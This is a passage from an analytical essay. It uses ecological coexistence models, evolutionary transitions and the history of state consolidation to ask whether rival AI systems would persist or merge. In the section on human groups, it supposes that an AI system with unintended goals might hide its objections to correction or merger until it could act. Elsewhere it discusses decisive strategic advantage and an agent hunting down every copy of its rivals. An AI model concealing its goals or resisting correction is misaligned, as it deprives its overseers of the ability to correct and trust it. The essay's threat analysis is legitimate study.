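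Small organisms have also survived alongside much larger ones. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants contain about 450 billion, bacteria 70 billion and animals only 2 billion. Two other mostly single-celled groups, archaea and protists, contain about 7 and 4 billion. So roughly 15 per cent of life by mass is still single-celled, about 40 times as much as all the animals, though the figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. The plants' share somewhat supports Premise 2, because bigger organisms did come to hold most of the carbon.

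### How much overlap two rivals can have

The standard model of competition between two species is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. If N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, then

(1/N₁) dN₁/dt = r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

(1/N₂) dN₂/dt = r₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

The left-hand sides are percentage growth rates, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates each species would have with no competition at all. The α terms describe how much crowding slows growth. For example, α₁₁ is the effect each member of species 1 has on its own species, and α₂₁ is the effect it has on species 2.

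On its own, species 1 grows until N₁ = 1/α₁₁. If a few members of species 2 then arrive, their growth rate is r₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁), which is positive only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. The same holds with the species swapped. Stable coexistence means that each species can recover from being rare, and this happens when each limits itself more than it limits the other.

Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, rewrites this condition in terms of two quantities. One is niche overlap, ρ, which runs from 0 for species that use completely different resources to 1 for species that use the same ones. The other is each species' overall competitive ability, κ. In his model, κ is the food a species can gather beyond what it needs to maintain itself, divided by how sensitive its growth is to shortages. The two effects on a rare newcomer then become

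α₂₁/α₁₁ = ρκ₁/κ₂ and α₁₂/α₂₂ = ρκ₂/κ₁

Both have to be below 1, so the species coexist when

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The table shows what happens when species 1 is the better competitor by 25 per cent, so that κ₁/κ₂ is 1.25.

| Overlap ρ | Range of κ₁/κ₂ that allows coexistence | Growth of species 2 when rare, as a share of r₂ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.30 to 3.33 | +62.5 per cent | Both persist, at about 84 and 69 per cent of the numbers they would reach alone |
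| 0.9 | 0.90 to 1.11 | −12.5 per cent | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1 | None | −25 per cent | Species 1 excludes species 2 |

When two species have a niche overlap of 0.3, one can be three times as good a competitor as the other without driving it out, but at an overlap of 0.9, a lead of 12 per cent is enough to drive the other out.

Anything that brings κ₁/κ₂ closer to 1 makes coexistence easier, but can't produce it alone. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) calls such factors equalizing and distinguishes them from stabilizing factors, which reduce niche overlap. If two species overlap completely and are exactly equal, neither tends to recover after a bad year, so their numbers drift at random until one disappears. Badali and Zilman's *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (2020) describes the same contrast in a model that includes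 chance events. In that model, one competitor soon dies out if they share a niche, but they form a stable mixture if their niches are largely separate.

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, note that the condition guarantees coexistence but isn't always necessary for it, because some species can invade only in large numbers. They also show that when resources arrive from outside at a fixed rate, the α terms depend on which species are already present, so overlap and competitive ability can't be cleanly separated. In the kind of model they use, no more species can stably coexist than there are resources they compete for.

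### What helps a species when it is rare

Species can create resources for each other. Hutchinson suggested that an efficient alga might need a vitamin that a less efficient one releases, so the better competitor would depend on the worse one. Kalambokidis and Travisano (2023), in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, found something similar in two yeasts that coexisted in the laboratory. Each grew to a higher density in liquid the other had used than in liquid it had used itself, perhaps because it could live on the other's waste.

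Even descendants of a single strain, which start out competing for exactly the same resources, can evolve to divide up a very simple environment. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have been growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors, in shaken flasks with a little glucose as the main food. In one population, two lineages separated after about 6,000 generations and have coexisted for tens of thousands since. One grows faster on glucose, and the other does better on what the first one excretes. Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced samples covering 60,000 generations and found lineages that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in at least nine of the twelve populations.

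Viruses and predators can also protect the rare. Many viruses infect only one type of bacterium and spread faster when that type is common. Suppose that type A would grow faster than type B by d in the absence of viruses, and that viruses reduce each type's growth by v times its share of the population. If A's share is x, the two grow equally fast when

x = 1/2 + d/(2v)

If d is 10 percentage points and v is 50, A levels off at 60 per cent. If v is 5, no share below 100 per cent satisfies the equation and A takes over. The two types can coexist this way only because each has its own virus. Chesson explains that a predator that eats both species can make exclusion more likely, since a large population of one prey supports more predators, which then eat the other.

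A third possibility is that no competitor beats all the others. Some *E. coli* make a toxin called a colicin. Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones (because resistance slows growth), and resistant cells outgrow producers. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three strains together. All three survived on plates when the researchers moved the colonies to fresh plates each day without disturbing their pattern. In a shaken flask, the producers killed the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then outgrew the producers, leaving only the resistant strain. The same thing happened on plates when the researchers scrambled the pattern.

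The review *Spatial structure* explains that location matters because it affects which bacteria benefit from a toxin. In a well-mixed liquid, a few producers bear the burden of making the toxin, while the whole population shares the benefit of the killing. On a surface, producers clear the space right next to them and grow into it. *Bacterial Communities* adds that in patchy environments, sensitive strains have places where they rarely meet a producer.

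The weakest competitor in a cycle can also win. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes an experiment with three engineered strains that each made a different toxin, in which the weakest strain came to dominate. A weak attacker leaves more of its victims alive, and in a cycle of three, those victims attack the strain that threatens it.

Hutchinson's preferred explanation was that the environment keeps changing. If one species takes about as long to exclude another as the seasons take to change, the exclusion may never be completed. But change protects a species only if some of the changes favour it. Chesson treats good and bad years as another kind of niche. Desert plants, for example, can each do best in different weather, but they also need a way to survive the wrong weather, such as seeds that stay dormant in the soil.

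### A transition that removed a competitor

Coexistence can break down when one competitor makes a large advance. In an experiment by Kalambokidis and Travisano, the advance was a simple form of multicellularity. They grew brewer's yeast with another species, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, for 19 days. In the control tubes, both species stayed single-celled and survived. In other tubes, they let the yeast settle for seven minutes each day and kept only what had sunk, which favours clumps of cells. *K. lactis* evolved clumps first. By the end, the researchers could find no brewer's yeast in 10 of the 18 populations that had started with both species.

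This is some of the best experimental support for the idea that the first group to unite might eliminate everyone who hasn't, but the researchers checked only about 100 colonies from each population, so brewer's yeast could still have made up 2 or 3 per cent of some populations. They had also imposed a rule that rewarded clumping every day. In a separate experiment that started with both species in clumps, brewer's yeast that began at 5 per cent had become more common after 20 days, with or without settling, so forming clumps late seems to have hurt it more than being a different species did.

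Lenski's bacteria evolved apart in time to save the weaker competitor, but competitors don't always do so. *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence* reports an experiment in which two beetle species evolved together without their coexistence becoming more stable. In one replicate, one species had already excluded the other. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, a study of a yeast and a bacterium, differences in competitive ability accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, and niche overlap for only 8.5 per cent. A widening gap in ability may therefore threaten a competitor more than growing similarity does.

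### What could keep several AI systems going

For AI systems, specialised tasks and private data are the closest equivalent to the separate foods that let competing species coexist. A system trained on one hospital group's records and another trained on a chipmaker's designs take few customers from each other. But the largest developers all sell general systems for roughly the same uses, and the mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested showed little sign of complementary skills. Small developers that adapt a leader's open model resemble the bacteria that live on another lineage's waste, except that the leader can decide to stop releasing its models.

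Countries are more like habitats. A government may require that its data stay inside its borders, or refuse to let its army depend on a foreign system. According to Chesson, habitats act as separate resources if the resources in them are used up and replaced locally, and much less so if the resources move between habitats. Electricity is mostly local, but chips move between countries unless export controls stop them. If every AI system in the world bought chips from one open market and nothing else limited its growth, then under the theory only one could survive.

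Whether cyclic advantage lets competitors coexist also depends on geography. An aggressive AI system could beat cheap ones, a well-defended system could beat the aggressive one, and a cheap system could undercut the well-defended one. But software can spread around the world in minutes, which makes the internet more like Kerr's flask than his plates. National firewalls and networks that aren't connected to the internet would make conditions more like those on the plates.

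Attackers have a reason to study the most widely used system, because a flaw in it gives them access to the most victims. If a system loses customers to attacks in proportion to its market share, the virus formula applies, and a leader with better technology might level off at 60 per cent instead of taking the whole market. This protection for smaller systems is weakened because the leader also has the most money to spend on security, which lowers v. And if the same attack works on every model, smaller systems gain no advantage, as with a predator that eats both species.

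Buyers can deliberately keep a competitor in business. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, it wanted a second source of the chip, and Intel licensed the design to AMD. If customers always spend at least a fifth of their money with suppliers other than the leader, the leader's share of spending can't exceed 80 per cent, however good its product is. This strongly protects rare competitors, but it guarantees only two suppliers, and it fails if the second secretly resells the leader's model.

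Being small also hurts AI developers in a way that it doesn't hurt bacteria. If staying competitive costs $1 billion a year in training, and each percentage point of the market brings in $100 million after other expenses, a developer with less than 10 per cent loses money, and the less it has, the more it loses. This is the opposite of an advantage when rare. A government or a rich parent company can cover the loss, but the developer's survival then depends on the funder's willingness to continue.

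Small numbers add another danger. Hutchinson worked out that an alga so rare that biologists would hardly detect it could still have a billion cells in a small lake. If each cell was equally likely to divide or die, the population would need about 200 million generations to reach even a 1 per cent chance of dying out by accident. His formula for the chance that N individuals have all left no descendants after t generations is

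(t/(1 + t))^N

With N = 5 and t = 10, this gives 62 per cent. AI companies differ from cells, but when only five remain, a lawsuit, a fraud or a bad investment can still remove one that had a good niche. New entrants would have to replace it.

### If every system can copy every skill

All these protections depend on differences between competitors, which general AI might erase. A sparrow can't learn to eat like a hawk, but an AI developer that sees a rival succeed at law or chemistry can collect similar data and train its own system to do the same. A sufficiently capable system might do this by itself within days. Niche overlap, Chesson's ρ, would then approach 1. At ρ = 0.99, two systems can coexist only if their competitive abilities are within about 1 per cent of each other, and real competitors are rarely matched that closely. This seems to be ecology's strongest argument for Premise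 4.

But copying also reduces differences in ability. If the weaker system can copy the leader as easily as the leader copies it, κ₁/κ₂ also approaches 1, and exclusion becomes slow. With an overlap of 0.99 and a leader that is 3 per cent better, the weaker system, once rare, shrinks at about 2 per cent of the rate at which it could grow alone. If it could double every year without competition, it would take about 50 years to halve. Neither system is safe, because chance increasingly decides the outcome, but competition does not quickly produce a single winner. If only the leader can copy, for example because it keeps its own methods secret, overlap rises while the gap in ability stays wide, and the weaker system loses the resources it needs to survive.

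Some niches also don't depend on skill. A government that wants control over its own AI may reject a foreign system however skilled it is, and a buyer who wants two separate suppliers needs a second one, however capable the first is. These niches could persist even if all the systems came to have the same skills. But they depend on governments and buyers remaining able to choose, and a decisive strategic advantage would take that ability away.

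The ecological evidence doesn't account for deliberate extermination. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a species harms its competitors only by crowding them, and the harm is the same whether they are common or nearly gone. A planning agent can hunt down the last survivors. Humans did this to the smallpox virus, which had its own niche and had recovered from being rare many times. Niche differences would keep a weaker AI system from losing its customers to a better one, but wouldn't stop an opponent that could find and delete every copy.

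### Measuring the overlap

Ecologists can estimate ρ and κ without knowing exactly what each species eats. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* uses a measure called sensitivity to competition. It is the proportion by which a species' growth rate falls when it enters an area that a competitor already fills, compared with its growth in an empty one. In the Lotka–Volterra model, if S₁ and S₂ are the sensitivities of the two species, then

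ρ = √(S₁S₂) and κ₁/κ₂ = √(S₂/S₁)

*A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* applied both tests to two small plants in wet and dry soil. It estimated their overlap and competitive ability, and checked directly whether each plant could increase from low numbers in a patch full of the other. The native plant could increase this way in both soils.

The same could be done for AI, at least roughly. Suppose that system B's revenue would grow by 10 per cent a month in a market without system A, but grows by 4 per cent where A is established. B's sensitivity is then 0.6. Suppose A would also grow by 10 per cent a month without B, but grows by 7 per cent where B is established, which makes its sensitivity 0.3. The overlap is √0.18, or about 0.42, and A is about 1.4 times as strong a competitor. Both would persist, and B would be in danger only if the overlap rose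 above about 0.71. Countries that block one provider could supply some of the comparisons, although they also differ from other countries in many other ways.

Because the dispute is about how these numbers change over time, researchers would need to repeat the measurement as models improve, to see whether overlap rises faster than the gap in ability closes. They would also need to know how long a new skill stays exclusive to its developer, how often an attack on the leading system works unchanged on the others, and how small a developer can get and still pay for its next model. If developers can't recover from a small market share, low overlap won't keep them in the market. And if buyers and governments keep paying for independence even when a single system is better at everything, several systems could persist with almost identical skills.

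## Whether human groups are an unfinished transition

The species in those experiments couldn't foresee the benefits of uniting or negotiate terms. People can do both, and they cooperate with strangers in groups of millions, yet no nation or company is a higher-level individual. Human groups are the closest case in nature to competing AI systems, and what they suggest about AI depends on why they stopped short of becoming such individuals. In *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, the biologist Stearns (2007) asked whether humans are stuck in the middle of one.

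### How far people have come

In the talk *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, Kesebir (2019) listed five properties of superorganisms and argued that human groups have some form of each. The last column of the table adds a comparison with copies of one AI model.

| Property | In human groups | In copies of one AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
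| Communication that ties members together | Language, symbols, dancing and marching in time | Fast exchange of text |
| United action | Shared goals, loyalty to the group, respect for leaders | Depends on each copy's instructions |
| Little inherited variation | Genes vary a lot, but shared culture makes members alike | Identical parameters |
| A common fate | Monogamy, food sharing and, above all, war | The developer can retire every copy at once |
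| Ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour | Guilt, shame, gossip and exclusion | The developer can retrain or delete a copy |

People don't have these properties all the time. In one experiment that Kesebir cites, psychology students conformed to the answers of other psychology students 58 per cent of the time, but to those of ancient history students only 8 per cent. Threats also bring people together, whereas ant colonies stay united even in peacetime. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 per cent in September 2001, and Kesebir says that such unity relaxes in times of peace and plenty.

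Stearns suspects that farming caused the stall. In *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, he writes that people moved from small groups of close relatives into large groups of distant ones 300 to 500 generations ago, which lowered relatedness within groups (Hamilton's r). Waring and Wood (2021) report two more of his reasons in their review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*. Migration makes neighbouring groups genetically alike, and trade makes them depend on each other, so both weaken selection between groups.

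Szathmáry and Maynard Smith put human societies on their 1995 list of major transitions because of language. But in a 2015 passage that Waring and Wood quote, Szathmáry wrote that human "group structure is too transitory" for a major transition in a purely biological sense.

In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) compare human history with the two steps of earlier transitions. In their account, our ancestors took the first step by defending each other against predators, sharing food with those in need and helping to raise each other's young. They began the second when language let them coordinate as a group and social norms held down competition between men. Hunter-gatherers in today's most egalitarian societies punish hoarding and press each other to share. Townsend and colleagues suggest that groups like these might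 have been approaching a kind of organism whose members aren't close relatives.

Private property then revived the competition, because richer men could have more wives and children. Genetic evidence suggests that between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, the effective population of women in parts of Africa, Asia and Europe was up to 17 times that of men, meaning that a few male lines left most of the descendants. Townsend and colleagues link this to competition between clans that traced descent through men. If they are right, this is mixed evidence for a stall, because rivalry between clans would have divided the wider society but could have made each clan more united. They admit that much of their reconstruction is inference, since empathy and cooperative defence leave no fossils.

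Others think people got further. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 17 the crude human superorganism* says that human evolution has "all the hallmarks of a major transition", though an incomplete one. *Ultrasocial origin of our existential crisis* argues that farming made human societies so interdependent that they act like single organisms, as ant and termite colonies do. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Yohay Carmel's *Human societal development* examines whether human society is becoming a new individual. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, his three tests are size, specialisation and whether the parts can survive alone. Societies have grown and their members have specialised, but no caste breeds for everyone else, and a society wouldn't gain offspring of its own even if nobody could survive outside it.

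### How different neighbouring groups are

Selection between groups works only if the groups differ. If every tribe has the same share of altruists, no tribe does better than another because of its altruists, and within each tribe the altruists lose out to non-altruists.

Biologists measure these differences with a number called F_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix and 1 if everyone within a group is the same but the groups differ. Suppose that each altruist pays c to produce a benefit of b, spread over the whole group. Within groups, altruists do worse by c, and a share 1 − F_ST of the variation is there for this to act on. Between groups, a group made up entirely of altruists does better than one with none by b − c, and this acts on the remaining share, F_ST. Altruism therefore spreads when

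F_ST(b − c) > (1 − F_ST)c

which simplifies to F_ST × b > c. This is Hamilton's rule again, with F_ST in place of r.

*Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) estimates F_ST for both culture and genes. It compares neighbouring countries, since groups mostly compete with their neighbours, and measures culture by answers to the World Values Survey.

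| | Average F_ST between neighbours | Benefit needed for each unit of cost | Example: a trait that half of all people have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture | 0.080 | More than 12.5 | 64 per cent in one country, 36 in the other |
| Genes | About 0.005 | More than about 200 | 53.5 per cent in one country, 46.5 in the other |

The middle column follows from the formula, and the last column assumes two countries of equal size. An act that takes one person a day's work would have to save the group about 200 days of work to spread through genes, but only 13 to spread through culture.

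The gap exists partly because migrants keep their genes but can adopt local customs. When a successful group absorbs a defeated one, the two groups' genes mix, which makes the populations more alike. But if the defeated group's members adopt the successful group's customs, that culture spreads intact. Bell and colleagues point out that selection on culture can therefore be powerful where genetic selection between groups is weakest.

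A later study of herding peoples in Kenya, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured 49 cultural traits in 759 people. F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 for clans and territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. At 0.215, selection between groups could favor a cooperative trait if it helped the group about five times as much as it harmed the individual.

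These figures show that culture gives selection between groups more variation to act on than genes do, but this doesn't bring people close to being a single organism. Even slime moulds, whose cells are almost clones, haven't completed a transition. The formula also assumes that a helper gives up the same amount whatever everyone else does. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) examines cases where that is false, such as driving on the same side of the road or sharing work that others might do. It finds that a higher F_ST can sometimes hinder a trait that benefits the group. This can happen when a group does best with a mixture of behaviours, because a high F_ST means that most groups have little mixture.

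### Whether culture is finishing the job

Waring and Wood accept that genetic selection between human groups is weak but don't think this has stopped the transition. In their view, culture is replacing genes as the main thing people inherit, and it belongs to groups more than genes do. One reason is speed. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint related to an article they published in *BioScience* in 2025, they use the breeder's equation:

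ΔZ = h²S/G

ΔZ is how much a trait changes per unit of time, h² is how faithfully it is inherited, S is the strength of selection and G is the time between generations. A human generation takes 20 to 30 years, but someone can learn a skill and teach it within a year. With the same h² and S, a cultural trait would then change 20 to 30 times as fast. Culture can also solve a problem before genes have time to adapt. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died, which weakens selection against difficult births.

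Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is how much of people's traits culture explains, as a share of what culture and genes explain together. The second is the share of the variation in people's reproductive success that lies between groups. If the number of surviving children people had differed greatly between countries but hardly at all within them, the second measure would be close to 1.

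They say that the transition is continuing and speeding up. But the evidence that culture matters more than it used to is much stronger than the evidence that groups are becoming individuals. A mother who needs a hospital to give birth still decides whether to have a child. Medicine also spreads across borders, which makes groups more alike. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* mentions societal "superorganisms" only as a far-future possibility, if the transition is ever completed. It also reports that the researchers warn against treating cultural evolution as inevitable.

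### Whether AI would have the same brakes

Probably the biggest difference between a citizen and a worker ant is that citizens still reproduce for themselves. A citizen who cheats can leave more children, however well the nation does. Currently, a copy of an AI model that served itself at the other copies' expense wouldn't multiply as a result, and if the developer retires the model, every copy goes. A company's fleet of copies might already score close to 1 on Waring and Wood's second measure, but its copies never had independent reproduction to give up. Companies do have something to give up, and this obstacle to merging seems as strong for them as for people. Copies could face it too if they ever started copying themselves without permission.

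Migration also works differently for AI fleets. When the copies within each fleet are identical, all the variation is between fleets, so F_ST equals 1 even if two companies' models differ only slightly. Borrowing a rival's methods makes the fleets more alike, but F_ST stays at 1 as long as some difference remains and each fleet is uniform. Variation within a fleet lowers it, for instance when customers give copies conflicting instructions. AI fleets could therefore be ideal units for selection between groups. According to the formula, this selection favours copies that make sacrifices for their own fleet, but it doesn't favour helping a competitor's.

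People also belong to several groups at once. According to Waring and Wood, Kesebir considers this a reason not to call human groups superorganisms, and Townsend and colleagues note that a person's groups may even compete with each other. Someone might work for a foreign company, worship with people from both countries and vote at home. If the countries quarrel, such divided loyalties make it hard for either to command everyone completely. Waring and Wood reply that membership doesn't have to be exclusive, as long as groups survive and reproduce. They add that stronger competition might lead groups to monopolise their members. An AI model can also answer to several parties, including its developer, its customers and the government that regulates it. However, its developer can change its loyalties by retraining it, which no nation can do to its citizens. Divided loyalties would therefore limit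 the developer's control only while the other parties had enough power to stop it from doing this.

The remaining obstacle is that people notice when others exploit them and can resist. Hunter-gatherers can often move away from someone who tries to dominate them, because they can find food elsewhere. Farmers with fields and stores have much more to lose by leaving. *Ultrasocial origin of our existential crisis* says that most people's health and quality of life fell sharply as farming populations grew, and Waring and Wood note that well-armed farming states still spread over most of the world. So intelligence alone didn't protect people from a bad arrangement once they had no good way to leave.

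People resist becoming parts of a whole that serves someone else, and this resistance can also help a group to unite. When hunter-gatherers stop a bully from taking everything, they suppress competition within the group, as worker ants do when they destroy each other's eggs.

Whether AI systems would resist in this way depends on whether they have goals of their own to protect. Shulman's copies would accept deletion, and developers try to train systems that accept correction. A capable system with goals that its developer didn't intend might be better than any person at spotting a merger that threatened those goals, and might hide its objections until it could act on them. Even if the systems didn't object, their owners or governments could.

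### Intelligence or biology

Intelligence may have kept human groups from completing a major transition, because agents who understand their own interests won't give them up. If so, very capable AI systems would be especially unlikely to merge. Alternatively, the obstacle may be human biology, since people are neither clones nor the offspring of strictly monogamous pairs. AI systems don't reproduce sexually, so they might come closer to merging than people have.

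Humans are a single case with both features, so it is hard to tell the readings apart. The comparison with other apes favours the biological reading. Chimpanzees and bonobos also breed individually and don't mate for life, and they haven't formed higher-level individuals either, though they are much less intelligent than people. We would expect the same of humans at any level of intelligence, given West and colleagues' finding about clones and faithful pairs. If anything, intelligence has brought people closer to a transition, since only humans cooperate in the millions.

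But removing an obstacle to merging doesn't give rivals a reason to merge, and intelligence may have given people a way to cooperate without doing so. Waring and Wood cite an argument by Simon Powers and colleagues that institutions make cooperation benefit the individual. In Kramer and Meunier's example, an individual always had 1 more offspring by not helping, whoever its partner was. If the group imposes a penalty of 2 offspring on anyone who doesn't help, an individual has 1 more offspring by helping. This is true whether or not the partners are related, and both still have their own offspring.

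Biology therefore seems to better explain why people haven't fused, and institutions seem to better explain why they cooperate so well anyway. AI systems lack much of that biology, so copies of one developer's system could become more united than any nation. Rival developers' systems could still cooperate through institutions, as people do, if someone can enforce the penalties. Even if humans completed the transition Waring and Wood describe, they wouldn't become a single agent, because that transition depends on competition between cultural groups.

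Experiments with AI agents could distinguish between the two readings better than human history can. Researchers could independently vary how capable the agents are and whether each controls its own copying, then let them choose between an enforceable agreement and a permanent merger. If intelligence impedes merging, more capable agents should refuse to merge even when they don't control their own copying. If reproduction is the obstacle, taking away the agents' control over copying should make mergers more common at every level of ability.

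## Why the world's states have not become one

States have competed for about 5,000 years. Unlike bacteria or beetles, they have leaders who can see a rival growing and plan for it. Over that time, hundreds of thousands of independent communities have given way to about two hundred countries. This is the best historical evidence for Premise 4, but it is less clear than it looks.

### A long fall and a recent rise

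In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 it had 193. He called the trend "irresistible" and thought it pointed to the political unification of the world.

Carneiro thought that war produces larger units when the losers have nowhere to go. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who farmed more productively than the Incas but lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Incas had an empire of some ten million. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move and clear new forest. On the coast of Peru, people farmed narrow river valleys with desert on both sides, so the losers had to stay and obey the winners. Villages became chiefdoms (groups of villages under one chief), and the strongest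 chiefdoms took over whole valleys. Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile and in Mesopotamia. The Maya built states without such barriers, so he added that crowded neighbours can also trap people, which lets the theory cover more cases but makes it harder to refute.

If he was right, AI systems that need the same scarce chips are like the Peruvian villages, while those that run well on cheap hardware can move away, as the Amazonian villages did.

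Carneiro's count gives Monaco as much weight as China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, uses an "effective number" of states instead:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the world's land area, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the states. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, N is 3.0, because the smallest state adds little to it. The same formula works for population. The table compares these measures with a simple count of states.

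| Measure | Early figure | Lowest figure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent units, all counted equally | About 500,000 in 1500 BC | About 60 just before the First World War | 193 in 2005 |
| Effective number by area | Perhaps a million before 3000 BC | 9 in 1925 | 24 in 1995 |
| Effective number by population | About 1,000 around 3000 BC | About 5 around AD 100, and again after 1800 | 15 in 1995 |

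All three measures fell a long way and then rose. In 1925 the British Empire covered 35 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of all land outside Antarctica. It and the other colonial empires then broke up, as did the Soviet Union in 1991. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *The Size of Nations* (2003) counts 74 independent countries just after the Second World War, and the number more than doubled in about sixty years. The simple count leaves out colonies, and part of the rise came from places that had been independent before Europeans conquered them.

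The population measure gives the least support to a continuing trend. It fell steeply between 3000 BC and about AD 100, when the Roman and Han Chinese empires existed. It has never been much lower since, and it shows no overall fall from AD 100 to today. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes large states repeatedly rising and falling over the longer history, with occasional jumps to a new record size.

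Taagepera also found that empires have grown much larger without lasting longer. The median large state has spent 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that figure hasn't changed in 5,000 years. Many of the size records came from absorbing nearly empty land, such as the Mongols' steppe and Britain's Australian desert and Canadian tundra. States have now claimed almost all such land, so to set a new record, a state would have to take territory from others or merge with them.

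### When the trend would reach one

Several researchers have extended these trends to the point where only one state remains.

| Forecast | Evidence | Date of a single world state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raoul Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires | 2200, with even odds |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Louis Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | About 3800, with even odds |
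| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | About 4300, with even odds |

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) revise the last two dates to 3700 and 5000 in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*. They combine these dates with estimates based on the largest states to get 4600, but warn that "projections are not predictions".

Forecasts of a world state differ by 2,800 years, which mostly shows that the trend is a poor guide to the date. Naroll assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. By 2005 Carneiro said a world state would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands. If the number of political units kept falling at the constant percentage rate that would have taken it from his half a million to 193, it would reach one in about 4350, some two thousand years later than he had projected in 1978.

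All these forecasts also assume that whatever reduced thousands of states to hundreds would reduce two to one. Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. Exceptions are rare (Tanganyika and Zanzibar united in 1964, and East Germany joined West Germany in 1990).

In *Is Political Evolution Over?*, Graber (2015) notes that the average population of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century, despite plenty of war and population growth. Graber suggests that nations may instead have been unifying in a new way, by giving up some of their autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. The paper reports a strong statistical link between this kind of federation and population density. However, the analysis has only 11 data points, and population density rose throughout the century, so it would correlate with almost anything else that rose. UN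 members also keep their own armies and can ignore most UN resolutions.

### What it costs to govern more people

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) offers a reason countries might stop growing. A larger country can spread the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but its people also want more varied things from that government.

In their model, people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and someone's position on it represents both where they live and which policies they prefer. Each country has one government, which sits in the middle of its territory and costs k however many people it serves. The government gives each person a benefit of g, minus ga for every unit of distance between them. If N countries of equal size divide the line, the average person is 1/(4N) away from a government, so the total cost of distance and government is

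ga/(4N) + kN

which is lowest when

N = √(ga/4k)

If ga is 400 and k is 1, the efficient number of countries is 10 and the total cost is 20. A single world state would cost 101, because most people would live under policies far from the ones they wanted. Twenty countries would cost 25, mostly because of the extra governments.

When people can vote to leave, the model produces √(ga/2k) countries, or about 14. People near a border pay the same taxes as everyone else for policies that suit them less, so they prefer smaller countries. A dictator who can ignore most people's preferences will rule a larger country, so the model predicts that democracy leads to secessions. It also predicts more countries when international trade is easy, because a small country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large home market. Both predictions fit the decades after 1945, though nationalism and the exhaustion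 of the colonial powers were also major causes of the new states formed then.

A world state is possible in the model, because one country costs less than two whenever ga is below 8k. In the example, ga would have to fall from 400 to less than 8. AI could reduce ga by letting a distant government adapt its policies to each town or person, but it could also make government cheaper to run, which would lower k and make small countries more affordable. If ga and k both fell to a hundredth of their values, the efficient number of countries would still be 10. But if every country needed its own enormous data centres for defence, k would rise and larger countries would have the advantage.

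Alesina and Spolaore leave out conquest, so their model shows which borders would suit people or their rulers. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those borders.

### Why Europe never had another Rome

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel asks why no empire reunited Europe after Rome fell. Rome at its height ruled roughly four in five Europeans, while no later power ruled more than about one in five. In China, by contrast, new dynasties reunited the country after each collapse.

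Part of Scheidel's answer is that kings lost power within the new kingdoms. The kings who took over Rome's western provinces gradually lost its system of taxation and rewarded their soldiers with land. Nobles, bishops and later towns gained power, and kings who couldn't command them were too weak to conquer their neighbours. China's rulers, by contrast, rebuilt a central bureaucracy that counted and taxed the population.

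Geography also helped keep Europe divided. Europe has mountain ranges, peninsulas and several separate fertile regions, while northern China has one large plain from which a ruler could dominate the rest of the country. China also borders the Eurasian steppe. Defending against mounted raiders gave its rulers a reason to raise large armies, and some raiders founded Chinese dynasties themselves. Western Europe was too far from the steppe for this to happen often. Scheidel considers later candidates for a new Rome, including Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and concludes that history would have had to go very differently for any of them to succeed.

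The geographical part of this account hardly applies to AI, because physical barriers like mountains don't stop software. The political part might apply, because a leading AI company depends on its investors, chip suppliers, staff and government, and any of them could refuse to help it dominate everyone else. Much of Rome's expansion also came before most of western Europe had organised states that could resist it. If the same holds for AI, a leader's best chance of dominating would come early, before its rivals had built comparable systems.

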